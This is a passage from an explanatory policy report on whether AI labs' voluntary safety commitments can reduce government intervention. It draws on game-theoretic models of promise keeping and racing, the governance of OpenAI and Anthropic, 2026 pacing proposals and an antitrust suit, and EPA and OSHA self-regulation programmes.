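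Most public pledges are weak signals by this standard, because a lab can make one without giving anything up, whether or not it intends to keep it. Only a lab that plans to break its pledge expects to face consequences later, and only if someone catches it.

Withholding a model is much stronger evidence. In April 2026 Anthropic decided not to release Claude Mythos Preview to the public because of its hacking abilities. According to the University of Maryland's *The Deferral Trap*, Anthropic had internally described it as its most capable model yet. Anthropic published a 244-page report on the model and gave selected technology partners access so they could strengthen their defences before other developers had a similar model. A lab that cared only about sales would have been reluctant to do this. But the decision also had commercial benefits. Announcing that a model is too dangerous to sell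 advertises how capable it is, and a release that led to a major hack could have cost Anthropic far more than the lost sales.

Quek tested the four kinds of signal in experiments. All of them could make a sender more believable when costs were high, but only signals with reducible costs also did so when costs were low. If this carries over to AI, labs might gain more trust from research that pays off only for a careful developer than from a similarly expensive gesture of another kind. However, Quek studied signals between states, and regulators dealing with a few familiar companies may judge labs' signals differently.

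A signal can also go out of date. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) consider how the United States might convince rivals that it would not use very powerful AI to threaten their survival. They see difficulties that apply to labs as well. An insincere country could behave well while that requires little sacrifice, then break its promise once it has an overwhelming advantage. Penalties that seem enormous today might look trivial after an AI-driven economic boom. Even if today's leaders are sincere, they may change their minds or be replaced.

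Patell and Guest are more hopeful about cases where rivals are unsure what the United States could do or would want to do. A little reassurance might then prevent a war. Similarly, a little reassurance might persuade a regulator to leave a release alone if the regulator already thinks Larkfield is probably careful and needs only slightly more confidence.

### When breaking a promise pays

Suppose Larkfield can gain G by breaking its promise on one release. People find out with probability q. If they do, they never trust Larkfield again, and it loses L in every later period through closer supervision, lost customers and departing staff. Larkfield gives each period's losses a weight of δ relative to the period before, so its total loss if people catch it is

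δL + δ²L + δ³L + … = δL/(1 − δ)

It has caught itself a bargain if the gain is larger than this loss multiplied by the chance of detection. It therefore keeps its promise only if

G ≤ qδL/(1 − δ)

With L = 10 and δ = 0.9, Larkfield would lose 90 in total if it were caught breaking its promise. If the chance of detection is one in two, it will keep the promise as long as it would gain no more than 45 by breaking it.

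| Chance of detection (q) | Weight on the next period (δ) | Largest gain Larkfield will forgo |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.9 | 45 |
| 0.8 | 0.9 | 72 |
| 1 | 0.9 | 90 |
| 0.8 | 0.7 | About 19 |
| 1 | 0.7 | About 23 |

Better detection helps a great deal, but it can't make a promise believable when the gain from breaking it is large enough. If skipping the tests on one especially valuable model is worth 200, Larkfield will skip them even if it knows that people will find out. To make the promise believable, the regulator would have to more than double the punishment in each period, to over 22. A lab's record on ordinary releases is therefore weak evidence of what it will do when one release is worth far more than the rest, as releases of its most powerful models are likely to be.

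A fall in δ does even more damage. δ can fall even if Larkfield is as patient as before, because it may think that the race to build powerful AI will end soon and that its reputation will matter much less afterwards. If Larkfield sees a 22% chance each period that the race will end before the next one, a δ of 0.9 becomes 0.9 × 0.78, or about 0.7. The largest gain it will forgo then drops from 72 to about 19, even though the regulator is watching it just as closely.

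If everyone knew which release would be the last, Larkfield would have no future trust to protect on that release, so the regulator would supervise that release closely however well Larkfield had behaved before. Larkfield would then have nothing to lose by cheating on the release before it, and the same reasoning would apply to each earlier release, back to the first. Uncertainty about when the race will end prevents this.

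These figures also assume that people never forgive. If they forgave Larkfield after one period, as the public does in Barro and Gordon's model, the first limit in the table would be 4.5 instead of 45.

Schelling thought people could build trust by dividing a large bargain into small ones. Suppose two people each agree to give a million dollars to the Red Cross if the other does. Both may be afraid to go first, but if they take turns giving small amounts, neither ever has much to lose. Larkfield could release a model to ten customers, then to a thousand, then to everyone, and let the regulator check its conduct at each stage. If the gain of 200 came in five equal parts, each would be worth 40, below the limit of 45. This works only if the regulator discovers a breach before the next stage begins, and it works badly if most of the money comes from the final stage.

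### Can a company's structure hold it to its promises?

This calculation depends on what the decision-maker personally gains from breaking the promise. A founder with billions of dollars in shares may be strongly tempted to release a model early, while a trustee with no shares may not be tempted at all. A company can therefore make its promises more believable by giving power to people who don't profit from breaking them. This is a commitment device, an arrangement made in advance that prevents or penalizes breaking a promise.

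OpenAI tried this first, with directors who had no legal duty to increase profits. In November 2023 they dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying they had lost confidence in him. TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI's Mistakes* reports that Microsoft, venture capitalists and OpenAI's employees, many of whom held valuable shares, pressured the board, and Altman was back within five days. Two of the directors who had dismissed him resigned. The board had the legal power to remove him, but it couldn't run the company without people who stood to lose money if he left.

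When OpenAI reorganised in October 2025, its business became a public benefit corporation, a type of company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside profit. The original non-profit, now the OpenAI Foundation, kept the power to appoint and remove those directors, and its safety committee had the authority to halt a release. On paper, the foundation could therefore enforce a safety promise directly. But it also held about a quarter of the company's shares, so it would lose money from a long delay, and the committee would still need the cooperation of staff and investors like those who brought Altman back.

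Anthropic, also a public benefit corporation, gave power over its board to a separate Long-Term Benefit Trust. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* says the company has arranged for the five trustees to have no financial interest in its success. The trustees hold Class T shares, a special class that lets them elect directors. Under the original plan, described in the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), they would choose one of five directors at first and eventually three. When Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026, the trust had the power to elect and remove a majority of the board.

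If Anthropic's managers wanted to release a model that the trustees considered too dangerous, the trustees could not forbid it. Libnanews' *Anthropic* explains that they don't set the company's strategy or vote on ordinary shareholder matters. They also can't dismiss the chief executive directly, according to NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?*. They would have to persuade the directors or replace them with people willing to stop the release. A lab can release a model in a day, so the trust is better suited to preventing a gradual drift away from safety than to blocking a single decision.

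Through a jointly owned company, Anthropic's seven founders cast 50.1% of the votes on ordinary shareholder matters, including the election of the directors whom the trust doesn't choose. Their share stays the same even if Anthropic issues more stock, so outside investors can't outvote them. This protects Anthropic's promises from investors, but not from the founders. Each founder owns more than 240 million ordinary shares, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. They have pledged 80% of their equity to charity, which reduces what they would personally gain from breaking a promise.

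The trust's control of Anthropic's board has weakened another safeguard, the independent committee that nominates directors. Because of that control, Nasdaq treats Anthropic as a "controlled company" and doesn't require its nominating committee to be independent. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that Anthropic is using this exemption to put its president, Daniela Amodei, on the committee. Anthropic has also set up a board committee on safety and risk, whose members at the time of the report were the head of the drug company Novartis and a former White House official.

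Schelling's question about who can cancel the bet also applies to Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust. According to *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, a large enough majority of stockholders could change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent before the flotation. The stockholders the trust was supposed to restrain could therefore have removed the restraint. The 2026 prospectus sets its own conditions for changing Class T, and a regulator deciding how far to rely on the trust would need to know who could meet them.

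People disagree about how well the trust would hold up. Brian Israel, Anthropic's general counsel, told clients and investors in 2023 that what had happened at OpenAI could not happen at Anthropic. Gillian Hadfield, a law professor who spoke with Anthropic while it was designing the trust, thought it could, as TheWrap's *After OpenAI’s Chaos, Anthropic Has An Opportunity* reports. Anthropic has since warned investors in a filing that the structure could lead to decisions that conflict with their financial interests, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*. Investors who buy after reading this have less reason to feel cheated if Anthropic delays a product for safety. But they were expected to value the company at about $1.5 trillion, which suggests they didn't expect such delays to cost them very much.

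### Who needs to believe it?

Promises can replace government intervention only if officials believe them. Officials can ask for private evidence when publishing it would be dangerous. For example, publishing the details of a biological weapons test may help someone build a weapon. CSET notes this tension between making a signal visible and protecting security. A lab might therefore convince a regulator with good evidence that the public never sees.

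A promise can make rivals less inclined to rush only if they believe it. They know the technology, but they also have a commercial reason to distrust the promise.

Employees often know most about whether a lab is keeping its word, and they can help others find out. In May 2024 Jan Leike, a leader of OpenAI's safety work, resigned and said that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". He then joined Anthropic. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, acknowledged the criticism and said that the company had more to do. Outsiders learn more from a departure like this than from another page of policy, because the person leaving gives up a job to speak out. But employees who own shares also have a reason to keep quiet, and the staff revolt of 2023 helped to restore Altman after the board had lost trust in him.

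The public can put pressure on politicians but sees the least, usually only what a lab announces and what journalists discover. If people react as they did in the pollution experiments by Malhotra and colleagues, they may be easier to reassure than someone who has read the test results.

### What happens when promises multiply?

In *Normative Inflation and the Crying Wolf Effect*, the philosopher Luciano Floridi argues that repeated promises can gradually lose their value, as money does when a central bank prints more of it while the economy produces no more goods. Similarly, if governments keep issuing urgent declarations about AI without any means of enforcing them, each new one has less influence on what people expect and do. His examples include the declarations from Bletchley in 2023, Seoul in 2024, Paris in 2025 and New Delhi in 2026. The first declaration may help countries agree on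 an agenda, but the tenth or twentieth may only show that they have failed to get any further.

He objects to non-binding promises that take the place of law, but not to those that prepare the way for it, as decades of voluntary data protection rules did for the EU's privacy regulation. To tell the two apart in advance, he looks for an expiry date or a review, a timetable for binding rules, specific duties for named organisations, and some form of monitoring or reporting.

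Floridi writes mainly about government declarations, but his test is also useful for labs' promises. The White House pledges and the companies' Seoul commitments meet part of it because they gave named companies specific duties, but neither set a timetable for binding rules. California's law on safety frameworks is evidence against the most pessimistic reading, since it turned an idea that began as a voluntary promise into law.

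Floridi thinks that empty declarations teach people to stop listening, but also that they give people a false sense of security, which reduces the pressure for real rules. He argues for these claims but does not measure trust. The claims are in tension, though both could be true of different audiences. Officials who have attended four summits may give the next pledge little weight, while members of the public who see only the headline may feel reassured.

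Careful labs may also lose credibility because of other labs' failures. Floridi compares the problem to a used-car market in which buyers can't tell good cars from bad ones and so offer a low price for all of them. If several labs break their promises, a regulator who can't tell which others are sincere may treat Larkfield's next promise as worthless too, unless Larkfield can show that someone outside the company has the power to enforce it.

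## Can labs keep safety promises while they race each other?

So far Larkfield has had to convince only a regulator, but it also has rivals, and they can make its promise much harder to keep. If Larkfield spends six weeks on extra tests and another lab doesn't, the other lab may take its customers and investors, and perhaps the whole market. Larkfield could make its promise sincerely in the spring and find by the autumn that keeping it means losing the race.

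*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) models this problem mathematically. In the model, labs that can choose whether to sign a safety agreement avoid reckless racing when it is dangerous and stay free to move fast when it isn't. Signing is voluntary, but labs that sign and then break the agreement are punished.

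### Why both labs cut corners

Two labs compete over many rounds of development. In each round a lab either is careful, which costs it c, or cuts corners, which costs nothing and makes it s times as fast. The labs split a market worth b each round in proportion to their speed. The first to complete W rounds' worth of work also wins a prize B, which stands for dominance of the market, and they split it if they tie. But a lab that cuts corners may cause a disaster and lose everything it has gained.

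Han and colleagues use b = 4, c = 1, s = 1.5, W = 100 and B = 10,000. Suppose the risk of disaster is 0.5. Larkfield's average payoff per round then depends on what both labs do:

- If both are careful, they tie. Half the prize is worth 50 a round, half the market is worth 2, and precautions cost 1, so Larkfield gets 51.
- If Larkfield is careful and its rival cuts corners, Larkfield loses the race. Its share of the market is 4/2.5 = 1.6, and after paying for precautions it has 0.6.
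- If Larkfield cuts corners and its rival is careful, Larkfield wins the whole prize in two-thirds of the time. That is worth 150 a round, plus 2.4 from the market, but it has an even chance of losing it all, so on average it gets 76.2.
- If both cut corners, they tie at the higher speed. Each would get 75 from the prize and 2 from the market, and the even chance of disaster halves this to 38.5.

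| | Rival is careful | Rival cuts corners |
|---|---|---|
| Larkfield is careful | 51 | 0.6 |
| Larkfield cuts corners | 76.2 | 38.5 |

Each lab gets 51 if both are careful and 38.5 if both cut corners. But each does better by cutting corners whatever the other does, so both end up with 38.5. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Trust helps a little, because cutting corners gains Larkfield only 25.2 against a careful rival, compared with 37.9 against a reckless one. But Larkfield still gains, so believing its rival's promise doesn't make it keep its own.

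In the next part of the model, 100 labs meet in pairs and tend to copy whoever is doing best. If 99 are careful, their average score is about 50.5, while the one that cuts corners scores 76.2, so others imitate it. When half the labs cut corners, those labs average 57.5 and the careful ones 25.5. Once every lab cuts corners, they all score 38.5, and a lab that went back to being careful would score 0.6.

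### How dangerous does the race have to be?

If the risk is below 1 − 1/s, or about 0.33 in this example, the labs do better when both cut corners, because they reach the prize in two-thirds of the time. At a risk of 0.2, each lab would get 61.6 if both cut corners and 51 if both were careful.

When the risk is high enough, careful labs do better on average and the others copy them without any enforcement. Here the risk has to be above 1 − 1/(3s), or about 0.78. The 3 is there because, against an even mix of rivals, a lab that cuts corners can expect three times as much of the prize as a careful lab. It wins the whole prize half the time and half the prize the rest of the time, while a careful lab wins half the prize half the time and otherwise nothing.

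The dilemma zone runs from a risk of about 0.33 to about 0.78. In this zone, all the labs would gain from being careful, but cutting corners spreads anyway. In part of it, being confident enough that its rival will be careful is all a lab needs to choose to be careful too. At a risk of 0.7, Larkfield would get 51 by being careful against a careful rival and 45.7 by cutting corners, so it would prefer to be careful. But being careful against a reckless rival would leave it with almost nothing, so it would have to be about 81% sure that its rival would be careful before it took the chance. Below a risk of about 0.67, even complete certainty wouldn't be enough.

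### What changes when labs can sign an agreement?

Han and colleagues next let each lab offer, before the race, to be careful in every round. The agreement takes effect only if both labs sign, and signing has a small cost. If a lab signs and then cuts corners, it is punished by being slowed down. In one version, the other lab punishes it and is slowed down too. In another, an outside institution such as the European Union punishes it. A lab that refuses to sign can cut corners openly without punishment.

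| Strategy | Against a lab that signs | Against a lab that refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Sign and punish cheats | Careful | Cuts corners |
| Sign but leave punishment to others | Careful | Cuts corners |
| Sign and cheat | Cuts corners | Cuts corners |
| Refuse and race | Cuts corners | Cuts corners |
| Refuse but be careful anyway | Careful | Careful |

The agreement removes the reward for refusing to sign. At a risk of 0.5, a lab that cuts corners gets a payoff of 76.2 against a rival that is careful with everyone, but 38.5 against one that is careful only with fellow signers. Two honest signers get 51 each, minus the cost of signing, so signing becomes the better choice.

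Punishment is meant to deal with labs that sign and then cheat. In the paper's example of efficient punishment, the cheat's speed falls from 1.5 to 0.5 and the punisher's from 1 to 0.7, so the punisher moves faster. If punishing slows the punisher as much as the cheat, the punisher's speed falls to zero, the cheat still wins, and some cheats survive in the population.

Han and colleagues compare these agreements with a system that punishes every lab that cuts corners on safety, whether or not it has promised anything. The same group studied that system earlier in *Mediating Artificial Intelligence Developments through Negative and Positive Incentives* (2020).

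| Risk | Best for the labs | If every corner-cutter risks punishment | If only signers who cheat do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.33 | Cutting corners | Cheap, effective punishment makes many labs careful when speed would be better | Labs refuse to sign and race openly |
| 0.33 to 0.78 | Care | Many labs still cut corners if punishment is inefficient | Signers who punish cheats dominate at lower risks, and labs that are careful without signing at higher ones |
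| Above 0.78 | Care | Labs are careful | Labs are careful, mostly without signing |

The results are similar when an institution punishes labs that cheat. If the punishment reduces a cheating lab's speed by only 0.5, the agreement works less well in the dilemma zone. This is not surprising, since the cheating lab would then move as fast as a careful one.

Han and colleagues see the main advantage of voluntary commitments as reducing what regulators need to know. A regulator that punishes only dangerous races has to know which races are dangerous, and early in a technology's life it usually doesn't. When agreements are optional, the labs make that judgment themselves by choosing whether to commit. This favours voluntary commitments, provided the labs know the risk and bear it themselves.

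### What the model takes for granted

The punishment in the model depends on somebody seeing the violation, and its timing matters too. Suppose a careful lab needs 100 rounds to finish, and a cheat works 1.5 times as fast until an institution catches it and cuts it to half the careful lab's speed. The cheat will lose if it is caught in round 30, but by round 60 it has done 90 rounds' worth of work and will still finish first, in round 80. The institution has to catch it before round 50, when nobody may yet know that the race is close to being decided.

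It is also unclear what would slow a real lab down. Han and colleagues suggest legal contracts and damage to the reputation of a lab that breaks its agreement. A court order to stop training would fit the model well, but a fine might not, because a lab that expects to dominate a huge market could pay it and continue at the same speed. The White House and Seoul pledges had no such penalty and did not make one company's duties depend on another's conduct. In the model, a company that kept these pledges was being careful without an agreement, and at a risk of 0.5 it would lose to any rival that was not careful.

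The model's most doubtful assumption is that a disaster hurts only the lab that took the risk. Han and colleagues say that cutting corners is best for everyone at low risk, but they count only the labs. At a risk of 0.2, two labs together gain 21.2 per round by cutting corners. If a disaster also did the public more than 106 units of harm, about twice what a careful lab earns, the expected harm would exceed that gain. The labs would still refuse to sign, and nobody would punish them. The model treats their freedom to refuse as a way to avoid over-regulation, but in this case it would be a reason for a government to step in.

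Labs outside the agreement go unpunished, which matters more when there are more than two labs. With two, a refusal means there is no agreement. With five, the four that signed would have to decide whether to stay careful while the fifth raced ahead. Staying careful would give the fifth lab an advantage, but racing would mean that one refusal had undone the whole agreement. Han and colleagues say that the basic race works in much the same way with more labs, but they leave agreements among many labs to future work. They also assume that labs learn from one another over many races, whereas there are only a few frontier labs, and they may run the race that matters most only once.

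Han's review of the group's work, *Understanding Emergent Behaviours in Multi-Agent Systems with Evolutionary Game Theory* (2022), describes a later model in which the pattern of contacts between labs varies, and reports that this can change how much regulation the race needs. Han also acknowledges that all the group's models of the race treat labs as either safe or unsafe. A real lab can run most of its tests and skimp on the longest one, which is harder to detect and punish than skipping them all. The review doesn't describe a version in which violations go unseen or disasters hurt the public.

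### Can labs agree to slow down?

In July 2026, people inside the labs described their position in much the same terms. The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* reported that employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta had signed a letter called "Pacing the Frontier", which cited "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow". The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist. Axios called the situation a prisoner's dilemma in its headline, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

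In the letter, the people best placed to make a voluntary commitment work asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the means of controlling the pace of automated AI research. The letter didn't promise that anyone would slow down and, as The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* points out, it didn't call for a stop or a pause either.

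In September, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, arguing that AI had begun to speed up its own development and that labs had to slow the improvement of their models so that safety work could keep up. He thought even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. He proposed three steps. First, each lab would admit embedded evaluators, outside assessors with nearly the same access as its own staff. Anthropic committed to this at once. Second, labs in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Third, their governments would seek an understanding with authoritarian states.

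The steps meet the model's conditions fairly well. Evaluators might see violations, and the agreement between labs would keep a careful lab from losing to a reckless one. But Amodei committed Anthropic to taking only the first step on its own. He didn't promise that it would slow down regardless of what its rivals did.

Altman agreed that the industry should pace frontier development and said OpenAI would adopt embedded evaluators too. Elon Musk, who runs SpaceXAI, also endorsed pacing but seems to have meant something different by it. According to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, he thought research was unlikely to slow and that companies could instead hold new capabilities back from the public. This would reduce the risk of misuse by customers but do little about Amodei's main worry, because a lab can use an unreleased model to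 build the next one.

Amodei thinks competition can improve labs' behavior as well as make them reckless. His November follow-up essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), describes a "Race to the Top" in which good practices attract staff and customers and other labs copy them. He tells new recruits to let the companies they turned down know which practice made them choose Anthropic, and says those companies then become much more interested in that practice.

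Han and colleagues' model has no such reward. If it were added as a bonus for careful labs, then at a risk of 0.5 the bonus would have to exceed 25.2, about half of what Larkfield earns from the race, to keep Larkfield careful against a careful rival. Against a reckless rival, it would have to exceed 37.9. A reputation for safety could plausibly justify better security or a few weeks of testing, but it would have to be extraordinarily valuable to make up for losing the lead. Amodei himself now wants legislation that includes speed limits on AI's automation of its own development.

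### A standards body for the frontier

The labs have also discussed creating an institution to set and check common standards. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed one in July 2026, modelled on FINRA, the industry-funded organisation that polices American brokers under government supervision. TechCentral's *The plan to stop AI from breaking the world* describes the design. The labs would fund the body, and independent experts would hold most of its board seats. It would test frontier models for dangerous abilities in areas such as hacking and biology. At first, labs would volunteer their models for review up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, a model would have to pass them before anyone could sell it in the United States.

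Constantin (2026) reported in *Hassabis wants a FINRA-style referee for frontier AI* that Hassabis also wanted the body to be able to slow the industry if necessary. Amodei preferred a federal agency, like the one that certifies aircraft, with legal power to block unsafe models. Both plans eventually rely on forcing labs to comply, and they differ mainly on who should have that power.

On 15 September, OpenAI confirmed that it was working with Anthropic and Google on an AI standards body, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). By the end of the month, the planned body was called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, noted that the labs had first wanted federal oversight and were now reportedly planning their own body.

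Without a government behind it, the body would have trouble with labs that stayed away. Scripps News' *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body* says Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, had reportedly advised President Trump against the idea. Hassabis wanted the rules to cover every frontier model regardless of origin, but he did not explain how an American body would get Chinese developers to submit their models. He hoped labs would want the prestige of being tested. That might attract a new company seeking recognition, but it is hard to see what it offers Meta.

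Labs that did take part would need a reason to act on bad results. In *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026), Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, an advocacy group, says that outside testers cannot on their own change what companies do. She wants agreed measurements, a way to report failures to those affected and a duty to fix them. In Han and colleagues' model, an institution that can detect a violation but cannot slow the violator makes no difference to the race.

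### Is it legal for rivals to slow down together?

American antitrust law bars competitors from making agreements that harm customers. Courts treat some agreements, such as price fixing, as illegal whether or not they did any good. They judge others under the "rule of reason", which weighs the harm to competition against the benefits. Companies that agree to improve their products more slowly could easily look like a cartel that agrees to produce less.

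Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, warned that fear of antitrust action might deter labs from cooperating even where the benefits were clear, such as by testing models together or sharing information about dangers. When Anthropic raised the possibility of a coordinated pause in 2026, Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, argued that the law might prevent it. An article on Lawfare, a website about law and security, proposes safe harbours for responsible cooperation and adds that officials could announce, without any new law, that they will judge good-faith safety research under the rule of reason. This would help with joint testing, but an agreement on the pace of development goes beyond research.

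Amodei anticipated the difficulty and asked the government in his essay to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman replied that OpenAI didn't need to wait for an exemption or a new law to start work. Six days after the essay appeared, four people who pay for AI subscriptions sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI in federal court in California.

The plaintiffs say the companies illegally agreed to slow down, reducing the value of their subscriptions. According to Huamani's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026), they date most of the coordination to 12 September, when Altman, Musk and Hassabis publicly agreed with Amodei on the day he published. They also cite the staff letter as evidence that it began earlier. They oppose an attempt to "substitute collective restraint for individual accountability", but they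 don't object to a lab slowing down on its own. They also don't object to the companies asking for regulation, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026).

The case may be weak on its facts. Four executives can praise an idea in public without agreeing to do anything, and Musk said research was unlikely to slow. In November the judge refused to separate SpaceXAI from the other defendants (Mathur-Ashton, 2026, *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action*), but the ruling was procedural and didn't settle whether anyone had broken the law.

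Even a weak case can make company lawyers cautious, and this one challenges the central part of Han and colleagues' solution. The plaintiffs would forbid Larkfield to tell a rival, "We'll slow down if you do," which is the promise that rescues both labs in the model. Larkfield could still be careful alone, but in the dilemma zone it would then lose to any rival that cuts corners. A plan for labs to punish a cheat together might attract even more suspicion. If the courts agreed with the plaintiffs, labs could make promises about pace only through a government waiver or a law.

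Promises could still reduce interventions, because a single antitrust waiver could support years of cooperation and save officials from ordering one delay after another. But officials would first have to accept that there was a problem. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit* quotes Trump calling the idea of AI taking over the world a "HOAX", although the White House later backed a voluntary accord with the companies.

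### Who gains if everyone slows down?

Critics of joint restraint say that it protects the companies already ahead. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that the race encourages bad behaviour, and calls a contest between a few unrestrained companies a recipe for the worst outcomes. But he points out that Anthropic was winning that contest and preparing to go public when Amodei, its chief executive, proposed slowing it down. Karpf doubts that the industry should police itself at all.

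The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* makes a broader accusation of regulatory capture, in which companies shape rules to keep competitors out. It compares the labs to drug companies that design the approval process for generic versions of their own products. Its main example is Amodei's support for letting the federal government block models that fail independent tests, which it regards as a way to restrict open-source AI. China Daily, a state newspaper, saw the proposed coordination as a club that wrote its membership rules before announcing who could join.

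Critics can point to Amodei's claim that coordination would let labs do safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI". He thinks this makes the plan realistic, since no leader will agree to fall behind, but to a company in fifth place it sounds like a promise that it will stay there. Han and colleagues cannot show whether coordination would keep trailing labs behind, because the labs in their model start from equal positions. They do share the worry about small firms, and warn that heavy regulation can leave a few large companies in control of a market.

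The objection is stronger against some kinds of restraint than others. If every lab had to improve its models at the same limited speed, the leader would stay in front. Expensive tests for every model would hurt small companies most, which is presumably why Hassabis would exempt start-ups and academic systems. But a limit that applied only above a dangerous level of capability would hold back the leaders first and give the others time to catch up, so rivals could see that a leader that accepted one was giving something up.

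## Have voluntary commitments replaced inspection in other industries?

Companies in other industries offered to police themselves long before AI labs did, and some regulators responded by inspecting them less because they trusted the companies' own controls. This worked fairly well for some American factories and badly for investment banks. These industries differ from AI in important ways, but their experience is the closest real test of whether promises can replace interventions.

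### Factories that report their own violations

The US Environmental Protection Agency's Audit Policy reduces penalties for companies that agree to check systematically whether they are obeying environmental law and to tell the agency about any violations they find. The law stays in force and inspectors can still visit.

Toffel and Short (2011) found in *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* that regulators treated self-reporting as a sign that a company was policing itself properly, and moved enforcement effort away from companies that had reported themselves. Those companies went on to comply better with the law and improve their environmental performance, so Toffel and Short concluded that they had deserved the lighter treatment. This is the best evidence from outside AI for the claim that voluntary commitments can reduce the need for interventions, because interventions fell while conduct improved.

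The benefits may have been limited to companies already behaving well. In a 2008 draft of the study, Toffel and Short looked at facilities covered by the Clean Air Act and counted abnormal events that released toxic pollution. On average, facilities that committed to policing themselves had fewer of these events, and regulators scrutinised them less. But both effects appeared only among facilities with clean records, which got what Toffel and Short call an "inspection holiday". Those with worse records neither improved significantly nor escaped much scrutiny. Regulators were therefore relying on what they had learned from years of earlier inspections as well as on the promise.

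*Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (Short and Toffel, 2010) examined what makes companies carry out these commitments. Companies were more likely to follow through when regulators were watching them and their competitors closely, and when the companies had made the commitment without an explicit threat of punishment. Those with poor records were significantly less likely to follow through. Short and Toffel concluded that self-regulation is useful but "cannot replace traditional deterrence-based enforcement".

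Inspections also give companies a reason to report their own violations. Suppose the full fine for a violation is $100,000 and a company that reports itself pays $20,000. Reporting saves money only if inspectors have more than a 20% chance of finding an unreported violation. If the regulator trusts companies enough to cut inspections and the chance falls to 10%, the expected fine for not reporting is only $10,000, and a company that cares only about money will stop reporting. *Creating incentives for industry self-policing* (2000), an economic analysis of the Audit Policy, finds for this reason that self-policing can reduce the cost of inspections but not eliminate it.

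Regulators can also offer companies too much immunity in return for auditing themselves. Between 1989 and 2003, some American states encouraged self-audits by letting companies keep them confidential or by giving limited immunity from penalties, while others offered much broader immunity. The economists Guerrero and Innes compared industries across the states and found that the limited protections tended to reduce both toxic pollution and government enforcement. Broad immunity increased pollution, because companies had less reason to prevent it, and also increased inspections.

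Over 90% of the violations that companies disclosed in the early years of the EPA's policy concerned reporting and record-keeping, which is one reason to be cautious about the EPA's experience. Some companies may have confessed to small faults to distract inspectors from larger ones. The drop in pollution Toffel and Short found makes it unlikely that most did this, but a company willing to admit to late paperwork may be less willing to admit to something that could close its factory.

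### Do careful companies volunteer?

Companies that volunteer may be the ones that would have behaved well anyway. Suppose 50 careful factories each commit two violations a year and 50 careless ones each commit ten. If 40 of the careful factories and 10 of the careless ones join a programme, its members will average 3.6 violations and the factories outside it 8.4. The programme will seem to have cut violations by more than half, even if it had no effect.

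Researchers can reduce this problem by checking whether factories improve after they join. But a factory might join because it has just hired a better manager, who would have reduced its violations even without the programme.

Whether the promise itself had any effect matters less to a regulator than to a researcher. If joining reliably identifies careful factories, inspectors can spend less time on them either way, and the public is safer as long as the inspectors use that time to visit careless ones. The EPA has thousands of other factories to inspect, but there are only a handful of frontier labs, so a government gains much less from knowing which labs to leave alone.

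Volunteering also has to be harder for a careless company than for a careful one. Toffel and Short think self-reporting meets this test better than most voluntary programmes, because admitting a violation has real drawbacks for the company. By contrast, programmes such as the EPA's WasteWise let companies set their own goals and required nothing more than a short online form. A regulator learns almost nothing from a company's decision to join such a programme. Most of the research Toffel and Short reviewed found little connection between taking part in self-regulation and measurable improvements.

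### Workplaces exempt from routine inspection

The US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), whose press releases about rule-breakers improved safety at other workplaces, also exempts some workplaces from routine inspections. To qualify under its Voluntary Protection Programs, which began in 1982, workplaces need comprehensive safety programmes and low injury rates. OSHA still inspects them after deaths and serious injuries. Morrison's *Integrity in question* reports that more than 2,200 workplaces with over 800,000 workers were taking part by 2009.

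In 2009 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, published *OSHA's Voluntary Protection Programs*. The report examined 30 participating sites where workers had died between January 2003 and August 2008. After a death, OSHA's regional staff could review a site's safety systems and decide whether it should stay in the programme. The GAO found no record in the files that the staff responsible for the programme had taken any action. Some of the sites had safety violations related to the deaths, and one had seven serious violations. As a result, some workplaces kept their exemption when they no longer met OSHA's definition of an exemplary site.

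Deaths at 30 sites don't show that exempt workplaces were more dangerous than others, which would require a comparison with similar workplaces outside the programme. After the GAO recommended a study in 2004, OSHA hired a consulting firm to evaluate the programme, but the study was badly designed and had low response rates. The GAO reported that OSHA knew about these limitations and had neither conducted nor planned another evaluation, so after 27 years it still didn't know whether the programme reduced injuries.

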